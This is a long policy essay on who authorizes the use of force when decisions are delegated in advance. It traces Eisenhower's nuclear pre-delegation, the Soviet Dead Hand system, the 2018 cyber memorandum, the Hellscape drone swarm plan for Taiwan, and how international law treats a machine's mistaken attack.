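In the 1950s President Eisenhower authorized a few commanders to use nuclear weapons if a major attack came and there was no time or no way to get a decision from him. Pre-delegation means giving subordinates authority in advance to use a weapon if stated conditions arise. Eisenhower's orders are the closest precedent for the patrol, which would also have a president's advance permission to fire, although generals and admirals held the authority he gave.

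### Eisenhower's conditions

Eisenhower feared that a Soviet attack on Washington would kill him before he could order a response. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that in late 1956 he authorized air defense forces in advance to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957, but took until late 1959 to approve detailed instructions for the commanders of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic and of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers.

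Eisenhower's instructions applied when "the urgency of time and circumstances" left no chance of a presidential decision. Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*, lists the attacks that could trigger them: missiles launched at the United States from a submarine, an air or missile attack on a major American force, a major assault on an area abroad where such a force was stationed, or a nuclear attack on the United States itself. Minor clashes did not count, but the attack did not have to be nuclear. If Soviet tanks had overrun the American army in West Germany, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. The authority lapsed as soon as the commander could reach the president or a successor.

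Commanders had the most freedom where a nuclear explosion seemed least likely to start a general war. According to a 1964 White House summary that the National Security Archive obtained, the only targets they could fire on without consulting anyone were military ones in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers. In other cases, they first had to do everything they could to reach the president without sacrificing their own forces. If the Soviet Union attacked only American forces overseas, commanders who could not reach the president, or could not wait without risking a catastrophic defeat, could strike the attacking forces but not Soviet territory.

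Eisenhower edited the drafts himself because he worried that loose wording would let someone assume the authority by accident. He said that delegating it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he did not want commanders to pass it further down without his approval. Only six or seven commanders were to read the instructions, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen them.

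This probably did not work everywhere. Daniel Ellsberg, a defense analyst who studied nuclear command in the Pacific at the time, later wrote that radio contact between Washington and the Pacific headquarters in Hawaii failed for part of nearly every day. The admiral there, Harry Felt, had therefore given similar authority to his own subordinates, some of whom also regularly lost contact with Hawaii. If Ellsberg was right, routine radio failures partly met a condition that Eisenhower had meant for a catastrophe.

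### What later presidents changed, and what Congress knew

In January 1961 White House aide McGeorge Bundy warned President Kennedy that a subordinate facing a large Russian attack could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy left the instructions that allowed this in place through the Cuban Missile Crisis. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide how to respond. Yet in March 1964 McNamara recommended that President Johnson approve updated instructions, and Johnson did.

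The most dangerous provision in the advance orders survived until 1968. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) describes the orders, code-named Furtherance, as they stood that autumn. If the president died or disappeared during an attack, commanders were to launch a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked, and even if the attack was conventional or an accident. In October, President Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended changing this. Under the new instructions, commanders could limit their response to the country responsible and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. "This was dangerous," the national security adviser, Walt Rostow, told Johnson about the old plan. By then, at least three presidents with capable advisers had approved or kept some form of advance authority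 without removing this flaw.

Congress had only hints that Eisenhower had delegated nuclear authority in advance. Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command, told lawmakers that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons. When Senator Barry Goldwater raised the subject in the 1964 presidential campaign, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised him to correct the statement, but he never did. At a House hearing in 1976, a retired vice admiral described a delegation to the air defense command but doubted that Eisenhower had delegated authority more widely. Historians wrote about the instructions in the early 1980s, and the government released the first documents in 1998, about four decades after Eisenhower approved the instructions.

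Secrecy hid the arrangements from the Soviet Union, but it also kept members of Congress from asking why an accident should lead to an attack on China. It may even have weakened deterrence, since an enemy would have less reason to kill the president if it knew that generals could still retaliate.

The nuclear scholar Bruce Blair wrote that the Clinton administration quietly rolled back pre-delegation around 1993. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, unnamed sources told reporters in 1998 that some elements remained. Whether any survive today is not public.

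### What pre-delegation buys and what it costs

The fullest analysis is *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, by the political scientist Peter Feaver and the cyber specialist Kenneth Geers. It starts from three demands that political leaders make of nuclear weapons. The weapons must always work when leaders order their use, even after a surprise attack. They must never go off by accident or without authority. Civilians must control them more tightly than other weapons. Measures that help meet one demand often make another harder to meet.

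Pre-delegation mainly serves the first. An enemy cannot prevent a nuclear response by killing the president or cutting the telephone lines, because the order already exists. The alternatives are worse in some ways. The legal line of succession runs through the vice president, the speaker of the House and other officials who may be dead, out of contact or unprepared to run a nuclear war. Passing command automatically to the next surviving official or officer could leave several people each believing they are in charge. Pre-delegation keeps legal authority with the president, who can set conditions as strict as desired and take back control once communications return. It also costs almost nothing compared with a communications network that could survive any attack.

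Authority handed down in advance works only if the commander can physically fire without the president, so locks that need a code from Washington would defeat the purpose. Feaver and Geers point out that such a commander must also be able to make an unauthorized order look genuine to everyone further down the chain. Civilian control then depends on the commander's integrity and judgment.

Invented figures can illustrate the trade-off in giving more commanders the authority. Suppose each commander has a 50 percent chance of surviving a surprise attack and a 0.1 percent chance per year of using the authority wrongly. With one commander, the chance of a response is 50 percent and the chance of a wrongful use over ten years is about 1 percent. With seven commanders acting independently, those chances rise to 99 percent and about 7 percent. A government that fears surprise attack will find the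 second arrangement attractive, especially because it can observe the enemy's missiles more easily than its own generals' mistakes.

The conditions for using advance authority are also hard to write. Narrow conditions may not fit the actual attack, while loose ones leave the commander making policy. Feaver and Geers consider the case for advance authority much stronger for defensive weapons, which have only a short time to work and are less likely to provoke the enemy if fired wrongly. The nuclear air defenses of the 1950s were still an awkward example, since their warheads would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada.

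### Why cyber conflict is different

Feaver and Geers find that nuclear and cyber attacks can both arrive very fast and by surprise, and that both involve technology few political leaders understand. In cyber conflict, even a human given authority in advance may be too slow, so they suggest that the closer equivalent of nuclear pre-delegation is an automated authority to respond.

But they also find two differences that weaken the case for delegating cyber authority. A cyberattack is harder to trace than a ballistic missile, because a hacker can work through computers in several countries, while a missile's path reveals where it came from. And a country can survive most cyberattacks, so its leaders have less reason to accept the risks they accepted to guard against nuclear destruction.

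Feaver and Geers would delegate mainly defense. A program can block hostile code without knowing who sent it, and network administrators already have the authority to do that. They think serious retaliation should wait until someone has identified the attacker. A middle option is to disable the computer from which an attack is coming, even if its owner is innocent. They would allow this in advance for grave attacks that nothing else can stop.

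In 2017, they expected an aggressive counterattack to need so much human planning that pre-delegation would rarely matter. This part of their analysis has held up least well, because autonomous programs may take over much of that planning, as Deeks argued in 2020.

### The Soviet system called Dead Hand

The Soviet Union also feared losing its leaders, so it built a partly automated launch system. Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, used rockets that would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining nuclear missiles. It entered service in 1985, and the commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it still worked.

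It is less certain what would have set it off. The main evidence is interviews with former Soviet officials that an American contractor conducted for the Pentagon. In *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), the retired general Varfolomei Korobushin says that light, radioactivity and pressure from nuclear explosions would trigger the launch, with no need for anyone to push a button. He adds that the system was off and would be switched on only in a crisis. But Viktor Surikov, an engineer who said his team had designed the automatic trigger, told Hines and colleagues that Korobushin had advised against it, that the head of the Soviet general staff had rejected it, and that it was never built.

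Valery Yarynich, who helped build Perimeter, gave an account that may explain part of the contradiction. According to ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, officials first had to turn the system on. It then watched for signs of a nuclear explosion and, if it detected them, tried to contact the leadership. If it could not, the conditions for retaliation were met, though the system was not fully automatic. In other versions of Yarynich's account, authority then passed to officers in a deep bunker, who made the final decision. The Soviet Union may therefore have built the rockets and sensors but left the launch decision to people, which would fit Surikov's story better than Korobushin's.

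A machine that is always ready to destroy the world by itself is therefore mostly legend, although some serious analysts still treat full automation as real. RAND describes Dead Hand as allowing a launch without oversight from national leaders, and lists a false indication by the system as one of three ways an accidental nuclear war could begin.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and Moscow was destroyed. This is a good argument for a system triggered by nuclear explosions on Soviet soil together with the silence of the general staff, since few innocent events look like that. The argument is weaker for a weapon triggered by a small craft turning toward a patrol boat, which can happen for many innocent reasons.

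### The 2018 cyber memorandum

The United States loosened control of cyber operations by letting officials below the president approve them. Under President Obama's rules, operations outside American networks needed presidential approval after a long review by several departments. In August 2018 President Trump replaced these rules with a classified order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13). It lets the president delegate some of this authority to the secretary of defense for particular missions, according to C4ISRNET's *Are Congress and the White House on a collision course in cyber* (2019). Congress had also authorized some cyber operations in advance in the defense act it passed in 2018.

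Lawmakers then struggled to find out what the president had delegated. In February 2019, leaders from both parties on the House Armed Services Committee asked for the memorandum, as Nextgov's *Langevin presses Trump for details on cyber ops* (2019) reports. The White House did not provide it. In July the House voted to demand all such memorandums on the Pentagon's cyber operations, as part of an uncontroversial package of amendments that passed on a voice vote, according to Roll Call's *House to Trump* (2019). Senators seemed less worried. Mike Rounds, who chaired the Senate's cybersecurity subcommittee, told a reporter for Roll Call's *House demands to see Trump's cyberwarfare directive* that he did not feel he needed to see the documents.

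The House committee read the memorandum in March 2020, more than a year and a half after it took effect. Jim Langevin, the Rhode Island Democrat who had pressed hardest to see it, said he was more confident that "the necessary checks are in place", according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long-Awaited Memorandum from White House on Cyber Policy*. His reaction suggests that the delegation was more careful than critics had feared. It also shows that the White House had withheld a document that reassured one of its main critics. In the defense act signed in December 2019, Congress had already required notice of any such delegation.

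The Biden administration reviewed NSPM-13. PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations* describes the concern that the military could begin operations without White House approval. WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher* (2022) reports that in May 2022 Mike Gallagher, a Republican representative from Wisconsin, urged President Biden to keep the policy unchanged because it let the Pentagon act quickly when operations could not wait. The administration did not publish its changes.

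On August 12, 2026, President Trump also extended cyber authority to private companies. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a program in which vetted American companies may spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups online, with approval and oversight from the Justice and Homeland Security departments. The program targets criminals, not governments, but the computers those criminals use will often be in other countries.

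### Promises to keep people in nuclear decisions

*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs a false alarm that illustrates why governments want people involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. In June 1980, a faulty computer part made displays at American command posts show missiles that did not exist. Bomber crews started their engines, but officers checked the radars and satellites, which had detected nothing.

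Congress declared it US policy in the fiscal 2025 defense act that the use of AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed at a November 2024 meeting in Peru that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The American policy statement has no expiry date, but it carries no penalty for breaking it. The statement with China is a political commitment with no way to verify that either side keeps it, and as of December 2026 it is unclear whether the Trump administration considers itself bound by it. Neither statement would have stopped Eisenhower from delegating nuclear authority in advance, because his commanders were human. The statements also don't apply to conventional weapons, so the patrol could sail without violating them.

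### A general can refuse

Eisenhower trusted his commanders to understand both what he had written and what he wanted. He told the Pentagon to brief them in person so that they would be "of one mind" about the "letter and spirit" of the instructions. A general who received a report of an attack could ask whether it made sense, try the telephone again, or decide that one explosion was an accident. Software that has classified a craft as hostile can't do any of this unless engineers anticipated the need and built it in.

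Human judgment can also fail by going beyond orders. Curtis LeMay, Power's predecessor at the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing for an attack. The instructions Eisenhower later approved permitted a strike only in response to an actual attack. One advantage of machines is that a boat's software would not exceed its orders out of zeal.

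The nuclear record is a poor guide to how often advance authority leads to mistakes. No commander ever used the authority, but the conditions for using it never arose. The patrol's software would have to determine hundreds of times a day whether its conditions were met. The cyber memorandum is an even weaker precedent for automatic fire, because it moved approval from one official to another, and a person still had to give it.

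Except against targets such as incoming bombers, Eisenhower's commanders also had to try to reach the president before using nuclear weapons. The patrol's orders let the boats fire without asking anyone, even when they could reach an officer ashore by radio. The Navy could adopt a similar requirement to Eisenhower's, making the boats ask before firing on a craft with people aboard unless the link was down or there was no time for an answer. Felt's experience in the Pacific suggests that the Navy would then need to know how often the link fails on an ordinary night and whether a rival could make it fail.

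## Who decides when drone swarms placed near Taiwan start to fight?

The nearest real counterpart to the patrol in the strait is an American plan for defending Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. In August 2023, US Indo-Pacific Command, now called Pacific Command, began calling the plan "Hellscape". If China sent an invasion fleet, uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft would attack it in the Taiwan Strait to slow it down while crewed American forces were on their way.

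Admiral John Aquilino, then head of the command, coined the name. Taipei Times (2024) quotes a description of "tens of thousands" of craft working together against thousands of targets across the western Pacific. Aquilino's successor, Admiral Samuel Paparo, said in 2024 that the swarms would make the invaders "utterly miserable for a month", which would buy time for everything else.

According to The Washington Times (2024), Paparo would deploy the swarms as soon as the United States detected an invasion force crossing the roughly 100-mile-wide strait. The United States could deploy the drones without letting them fire. But the invasion fleet may not have attacked anyone by then, so an American drone could fire the first shot between the United States and China.

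### From Replicator to a $54 billion request

The Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to supply such craft, in the same month that Aquilino named the plan. Naval News' *Breaking Down the U.S. Navy’s ‘Hellscape’ in Detail* describes the program and the plan as closely related. Replicator aimed to field several thousand cheap, expendable drones within two years but reportedly delivered only hundreds in that time. Defense One's *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) attributes the shortfall to the lack of a permanent home and steady funding. In November 2025 the Pentagon confirmed to The Washington Times (2025) that it had moved the whole portfolio to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, or DAWG, under US Special Operations Command.

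The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested up to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much (DefenseScoop, 2026). But $53.6 billion of that request depends on a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that can't be filibustered in the Senate. By September the bill looked increasingly unlikely to pass, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’* (2026). If it fails, the group would be left with about $1 billion.

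Only part of the full sum would buy drones. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down a request for the same amount, including $16.9 billion for uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defenses against them, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack and $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", the software that lets drones work together.

The largest deliveries on the public record went to the Middle East. In November the Pentagon said it had sent more than 25,000 systems there during 2026 (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*, 2026). About 24,000 of these were defenses against drones. The rest included some 1,300 attack drones and 100 uncrewed boats and submarines, far fewer than Hellscape would need.

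There is no public count of American drones within reach of Taiwan. DroneXL (2026) describes DAWG as the buyer of larger attack drones with the range for the Pacific, while a separate program buys small ones. In May 2026, American forces in the Philippines practiced using attack drones against targets representing Chinese amphibious vehicles. The exercise shows that they are preparing to fight a Chinese amphibious landing, but it doesn't show whether they have enough drones to do so.

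### Taiwan's own drones

Taiwan is building its own Hellscape. CNAS's *Embracing a Hellscape Strategy to Defend Taiwan* (2026) recommends combining drones with artillery, mines and mobile air defenses to destroy an invasion force. On December 4, The Wall Street Journal's *See the Drone ‘Hellscape’ That Taiwan Hopes Will Stop China* (2026) described aerial, surface and underwater drones attacking in a ring around the island.

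Some of these weapons are already in service. *Taiwanese Forces Deploy American-made Attack Drones Against Maritime Targets* (Lariosa, 2026) reports that Taiwan's army has received around 2,000 Altius-600s, American attack drones that carry a nine-pound warhead up to 99 miles. They hit targets at sea for the first time in June 2026. Taiwan also planned to activate a Littoral Combat Command in July to use drones, missiles and fast boats against ships within 24 nautical miles of its coast. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan working on autonomous drone swarms* reports that an autonomous swarm project had finished flight simulations and was moving toward trials over the sea.

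Taiwan's government decides when to fire its own drones. The US Congress receives notice of large US arms sales and can pass a law to block one, but it has no vote on how Taiwan uses the drones it buys. If Taiwan did most of the early fighting with its own weapons, the United States could help slow an invasion without entering the war on the first day.

### What is secret about the American plan

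Paparo said Hellscape would use "classified capabilities", and Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who leads DAWG, said in September that all of its systems are classified. The public therefore cannot know whether the craft would choose their own targets or how long they could stay active. It is also unclear what they would do if they lost contact with their operators, or which commander could activate them.

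The public rules, mainly the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and the standing rules of engagement, do not establish who could order a swarm to attack a fleet heading for Taiwan rather than for US forces. No public document allows a commander to order this without the president's approval, but none clearly prohibits it.

*Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, a June 29, 2026 memo from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), puts DAWG under a new official who oversees most drone programs. This manager can direct other offices' drone work, but that power "does not extend to the operational employment of military forces". The manager also classifies the portfolio's technology and operational concepts, and leads its dealings with Congress on developing, buying and fielding drones. Lawmakers will therefore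 mostly hear about the swarms from an office that builds them but has no authority over when they fight.

The Pentagon could safely announce who must approve a swarm's first attack. The government openly says that only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and an enemy gains little from knowing it. The Pentagon would still have good reasons to hide how many drones it has, where it stores them and which radio frequencies they use.

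### Five decisions before a drone fires

Congress has the most control over the first decision, whether to buy the weapons. It can refuse the money, as it may be about to do with most of the $54.6 billion, or attach conditions to it. The Pentagon also needs legislation to establish the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth wants to open by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Lawmakers could use that bill to ask who may release a swarm. But an appropriation for drones does not specify when to use them, and members may vote for the weapons without meaning to approve a war.

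The second decision is where to store them. A Chinese fleet moving at 15 knots would cross the strait in about six hours, while an uncrewed boat leaving Guam at 20 knots would take about three days to reach Taiwan. The boats would therefore have to wait much closer, perhaps in Japan or the northern Philippines, or put to sea before the fleet did. The president and the secretary of defense decide where American weapons go, but the host government has to agree. Under a 1960 understanding, the United States must also consult Japan before launching combat operations from bases there, except in response to an attack on Japanese territory. Japan's government might therefore hear of an attack on the Chinese fleet before Congress did.

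Congress pays for storage sites and can restrict them. The War Powers Resolution requires the president to report to Congress when combat-equipped forces enter foreign territory or waters, though this report does not start the 60-day clock. The requirement exempts deployments that relate only to supply, repair, replacement or training. A president could argue that storing drones in a warehouse relates only to supply, or that drones without crews are not "armed forces".

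Third, someone has to order the craft to sea. The secretary normally approves major deployments, and the regional commander then moves the forces. Congress could forbid a deployment by law but has no routine vote on it. Deployment is probably the last step officials could treat as a precaution, because they can still call the craft back. But it also puts American weapons where a Chinese ship may ram, seize or shoot at them.

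The fourth decision is to activate the swarm. A regional commander might be allowed to order this, or the president might reserve that authority. The fifth decision is to release the weapons against particular ships. Unit self-defense does not cover this if no American unit is under threat, and under the standing rules only the president or the secretary may authorize the defense of foreign forces such as Taiwan's. The public rules therefore suggest that a civilian must approve an attack on a fleet that threatens only Taiwan, but that approval could come days ahead, in the orders that send the craft to sea.

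Six hours is enough time to reach a president. An invasion would probably also need weeks of preparation that satellites could see, which would give Congress time to debate if its leaders were willing. The need for speed is therefore a weak reason to let a swarm start fighting without a fresh decision, and the risk of jamming is a better one.

### Why jamming moves the last decision earlier

A person can approve a target only while a radio link carries information from the craft and orders back to it. If 10,000 craft each sent their operators a modest video stream of one megabit per second, the network would have to carry ten gigabits per second, even without jamming. In the blog post *INDOPACOM's Most Likely COA contra the PRC?*, the pseudonymous naval blogger CDR Salamander asks the plan's supporters for a similar estimate that accounts for jamming and the loss of satellites.

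China is likely to attack these links. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a study for the US Naval War College, found that Chinese defense experts recommend countering the plan with better electronic warfare, shipborne lasers and attacks on American supply lines.

If commanders expect jamming only around the fleet, they have to approve the attack before the craft enter that area, perhaps an hour before the first shot. If they expect jamming across the whole strait, they have to approve it at launch. If they think China could cut off the storage sites too, they may want to leave orders there before the crisis begins. The earlier they approve the attack, the less they know about the ships the craft will meet.

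Designers can recover some of this control. A short coded order needs far less bandwidth than video and is harder to jam, so craft could wait on station, unable to attack, until they received one. But if jamming blocked even that order, the fleet would sail past them. Craft that attacked unless ordered to stop would still work despite jamming, but the president might be unable to stop them. Treating a lost signal as permission to attack would be worse, because Chinese jamming during an exercise could then start the attack.

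### How a swarm differs from a minefield

Navies have long used mines, which work without a radio link. The last human decision comes when someone lays or arms a mine, which can then sink any ship that sets it off. In May 1972 President Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbors without a vote in Congress. He announced it on television, and the mines stayed inactive for about three days so that foreign ships could leave. No officer approved a particular target, but the public knew that the president had decided to use force and where he would use it.

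The law on naval mines already limits this kind of advance decision. The 1907 Hague convention on mines requires governments to warn ships about the danger zones as soon as military needs permit. It also requires unanchored contact mines to become harmless within an hour after their user loses control of them. The US Navy's legal handbook allows armed mines in international waters before a war only under the most demanding requirements of self-defense. It allows controlled mines, which cannot explode until someone sends an arming order, as long as they do not unreasonably interfere with other uses of the sea.

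A swarm waiting for its activation order is much like a controlled minefield. Once active, it can go looking for ships, while a minefield stays where it is. This matters for who starts the war, because a captain who knows about a minefield chooses whether to enter it, but a Chinese captain can't see the boundary of a swarm's search, which exists only in its software.

The United States could make a swarm more like a minefield by announcing a zone and allowing the craft to attack only warships that entered it. It could also adapt the one-hour rule by making the craft harmless after a set time without contact. Announcing the zone would be a serious step in a strait full of merchant ships, and China might treat it as a threat of war. But the president would have to act openly, and Congress could respond before anyone fired.

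### What the president's own lawyers would have to argue

In *War Powers and the Return of Major Power Conflict*, former State Department lawyer Scott Anderson examines how the executive branch's view of its war powers would apply to a conflict with China or Russia. Since a 2011 Justice Department opinion on Libya, administrations of both parties have asked whether an operation serves an important national interest and whether its expected "nature, scope, and duration" would make it a war, which Congress must approve first.

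The second question has rarely stopped a president from using force. The lawyers consider the likely casualties, how long American troops would be in danger, and the risk that a first strike leads to a wider conflict. They have treated air and sea strikes as fairly safe on all three points, because opponents such as Libya were too weak to do much in reply.

Anderson argues that these assumptions do not hold for China. It can strike back at long range, and it may feel that it has to respond even to a limited attack to keep its threats credible. He cites CSIS wargames in which the United States suffered 6,900 to 10,000 casualties in the first four weeks of a war over Taiwan, a daily rate nearly four times that of Korea and Vietnam. Most of the dead were aviators, sailors and support staff, not ground troops.

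A drone swarm could put Americans at risk because China could answer the loss of its troopships by firing at the staffed American bases that sent the drones. Under the executive's own test, this risk of escalation counts as well as the danger to those who carry out the first attack. A president might still argue that a swarm puts no Americans at risk. The Obama administration used a similar argument to claim that its operations in Libya were not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, and the Trump administration did the same in November 2025 for its strikes on alleged drug boats (Ravert, 2026, *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers*).

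Under its own theory, the executive branch should usually go to Congress before releasing a swarm on a Chinese fleet. Anderson expects presidents to look for ways around this limit. They could return to the Truman administration's position in the Korean War that no such limit exists, or act first and ask Congress to ratify the decision afterwards. They could also rely on self-defense, the only argument narrower than Truman's that might avoid the limit altogether instead of postponing it. Anderson describes "tripwires", troops whose presence on an ally's territory makes an attack there likely to threaten Americans too.

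Uncrewed boats would make a poor tripwire for war. The president's claim to act without Congress is strongest when American lives are at risk, and sinking an uncrewed boat does not endanger any. The government could still argue that the boats are part of the armed forces, but that is a weak basis for a war with a nuclear power.

The War Powers Resolution's deadline of 60 to 90 days would not help Congress much at the start of a war. Anderson expects it to be harder to evade in a war between major powers than it has been in small ones. But Paparo's swarms are supposed to finish their job in a month, so they could sink a fleet or be used up before the law required anyone to withdraw.

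### What the Taiwan Relations Act requires

Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act in 1979, after President Carter moved diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to mainland China. The act does not promise that the United States will defend Taiwan, though people often think it does. It requires the United States to make available the weapons Taiwan needs to defend itself. It also sets a policy of keeping the American capacity to resist force or coercion against Taiwan. That policy supports building something like Hellscape, but it does not order anyone to use that capacity.

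Under the Taiwan Relations Act, the president must promptly inform Congress if a threat to Taiwan endangers American interests. The president and Congress "shall determine, in accordance with constitutional processes," how to respond. This is the closest US law comes to establishing who decides. The act does not define those processes, so a president could claim that acting alone is one of them. But a president could not easily use the act as permission to fight, because under the War Powers Resolution a statute authorizes hostilities only if it specifically says so.

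### Three ways a crisis could begin

If China opens the war by firing missiles at American ships and bases, the ships' captains may fire back at once, and few lawyers doubt that the president may repel the attack. An automated defense against incoming missiles raises no new question about who chose war, but releasing the whole swarm against an invasion fleet 300 miles away is a counterattack. It may be justified, particularly if that fleet is part of the same attack, but the president has time to order it separately. If China shoots only at drones, the case for a wide response is much weaker.

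In the second case, China attacks Taiwan but avoids American forces, so releasing a swarm would be the first American use of force against China. The United States ended its defense treaty with Taiwan in 1980, and according to Anderson, even the treaties still in force do not replace congressional approval for a major war. The president would have to decide within hours. Anderson writes that Congress has taken at least 48 hours to pass even nearly unanimous authorizations, though it was quicker after Pearl Harbor, and a single senator can delay a bill for up to two weeks. The president would most likely act first and ask for approval later. Congress would then be voting on a war in which Americans might already have died, and refusing to approve it would look like abandoning them.

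This is the case where advance orders would most damage Congress's role. If the drones were already active, even the president would not have to decide on the day fighting began that Taiwan was worth a war, because the order that sent them to sea would have settled the question.

The third case is a blockade without shooting. Chinese coast guard ships might stop merchant vessels for "customs inspections" and turn some of them away. The Taiwan Relations Act treats embargoes against Taiwan as a matter of grave concern, so the president would probably have to inform Congress. But with no invasion fleet and perhaps no imminent attack, a swarm built to destroy troopships would have no obvious lawful target. The president might send warships to escort merchant vessels instead. Anderson mentions escorts as an operation whose risk of escalation might be low enough not to require a vote in Congress.

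Escorting ships would raise the problem with the standing rules again, because those rules count force used to impede the American mission as a hostile act. A coast guard cutter that pushes an escorted tanker aside might qualify, and activated drones nearby could target it. Keeping the swarm switched off would be safer. A blockade usually takes weeks to do serious harm, so Congress would also have more time to vote than in either of the other cases.

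### Assured response or accidental war

The case for advance orders is that they could make the American response more certain. China's leaders may hope to take Taiwan while Washington is still arguing about whether to fight, or to cut the president off from the forces in the strait. A swarm that would attack in either case would remove that hope.

Chinese reactions give this argument some support. Easton reports that a Chinese defense ministry spokesman said Hellscape's supporters "should prepare to burn in hell", while military media dismissed the United States as a "paper tiger". Many Chinese military experts still take the plan seriously. But they are impressed by its use of large numbers of cheap drones, and Easton thinks China's leaders are probably not convinced that the United States has succeeded in building them. Building more drones would reduce that doubt more than faster permission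 to fire would. China's military already expects the United States to intervene, so automatic fire would do little to strengthen that expectation.

An automatic response would also fit poorly with American policy, which has long left unclear whether the United States would fight for Taiwan. Greggo (2024), in *Does the Hellscape strategy undermine U.S. strategic ambiguity regarding Taiwan?*, raised this problem soon after Paparo's interview. The United States can plan to fight and keep this ambiguity as long as the president can still decide not to carry out the plan, but a swarm that nobody can stop would end it.

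The danger is that a crisis maneuver looks like an invasion. On December 5, 2026, Paparo said that Chinese training that year was the largest the United States had ever seen (Altman, 2026, *China’s Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*). He also described Chinese forces entering the zone just outside Taiwan's territorial waters. An exercise with troopships might differ from an invasion only in whether the ships turn around, and China could use such an exercise as cover for an attack.

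An example with invented numbers shows how much automatic fire would have to reduce the chance of invasion to offset the risk of accidental war. Suppose China holds two big exercises a year, and each has a 1 percent chance of setting off an active swarm by mistake. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false start is about 18 percent. If the chance of an invasion over the same period would be 20 percent without automatic fire, automatic fire would have to cut it to about 2 percent to keep the total risk of war the same. This assumes that every false start becomes a war. If only half did, the chance of invasion would still have to fall to about 12 percent.

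The craft could deter an invasion without being active during exercises. Officials could send them to sea unable to attack when a fleet assembles, and require an order from the president to activate them for a few hours at a time. To block that order, China would have to jam every route to thousands of craft at the right moment. Anderson points out that threats are more credible when a president clearly has the legal authority to carry them out, and that a vote of Congress is the best way to provide that clear authority. A 2021 proposal to authorize force in advance to defend Taiwan won almost no support, so for now the president would have to rely on disputed powers.

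## Does a machine's mistaken attack give the other state a right to fight back?

Suppose the craft that the patrol sank on the nineteenth night was a fishing vessel from the far shore, its crew of four died, and the neighbor's navy sends a warship. International law may permit that warship to fire even if the sinking was a mistake, because the right of self-defense depends mainly on how serious an attack is and whether force is still needed to stop it. The mistake matters more in determining what the United States owes afterwards.

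### The ban on force and its exception

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter prohibits states from using or threatening force against each other. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council takes the measures needed to restore peace. Customary law also requires that the force be necessary, meaning that the state has no reasonable alternative, and proportionate.

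Whether force is necessary depends partly on timing, as Roscini (2026) explains in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*. A state may use force to halt an attack in progress. Once the attack is over, the state may still act to prevent another, but a response after the danger has passed is an unlawful reprisal. Lawyers disagree about whether a state may fire before an attack begins. Roscini argues that if it may, the attack must be unavoidable and so close that no time remains for alternatives. Under the American standing rules, "imminent" need not mean immediate, so the patrol's software could follow its orders and still fire too early by Roscini's stricter standard.

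Most scholars judge proportionality by what is needed to stop the attack, not by the damage it did. A defender may therefore sometimes use more force than the attacker, but the damage still serves as a check on the response. In 1988, after a mine badly damaged a US warship without killing anyone, US forces destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft. The International Court of Justice found in its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment that this response was not proportionate.

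### How grave must an attack be?

In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the same court held that only force of serious scale and effects counts as an armed attack, as distinct from a "mere frontier incident". The United States rejects this threshold and, as Roscini notes, treats any unlawful use of force as an armed attack that can justify self-defense.

Under the International Court of Justice's approach, sinking one fishing vessel is probably not an armed attack. In 2005 an arbitral commission on the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia held that border clashes between small infantry units were not armed attacks, even when people died. Sinking a warship may be different, since the court in *Oil Platforms* left open whether mining a single military vessel could be enough to trigger the right of self-defence.

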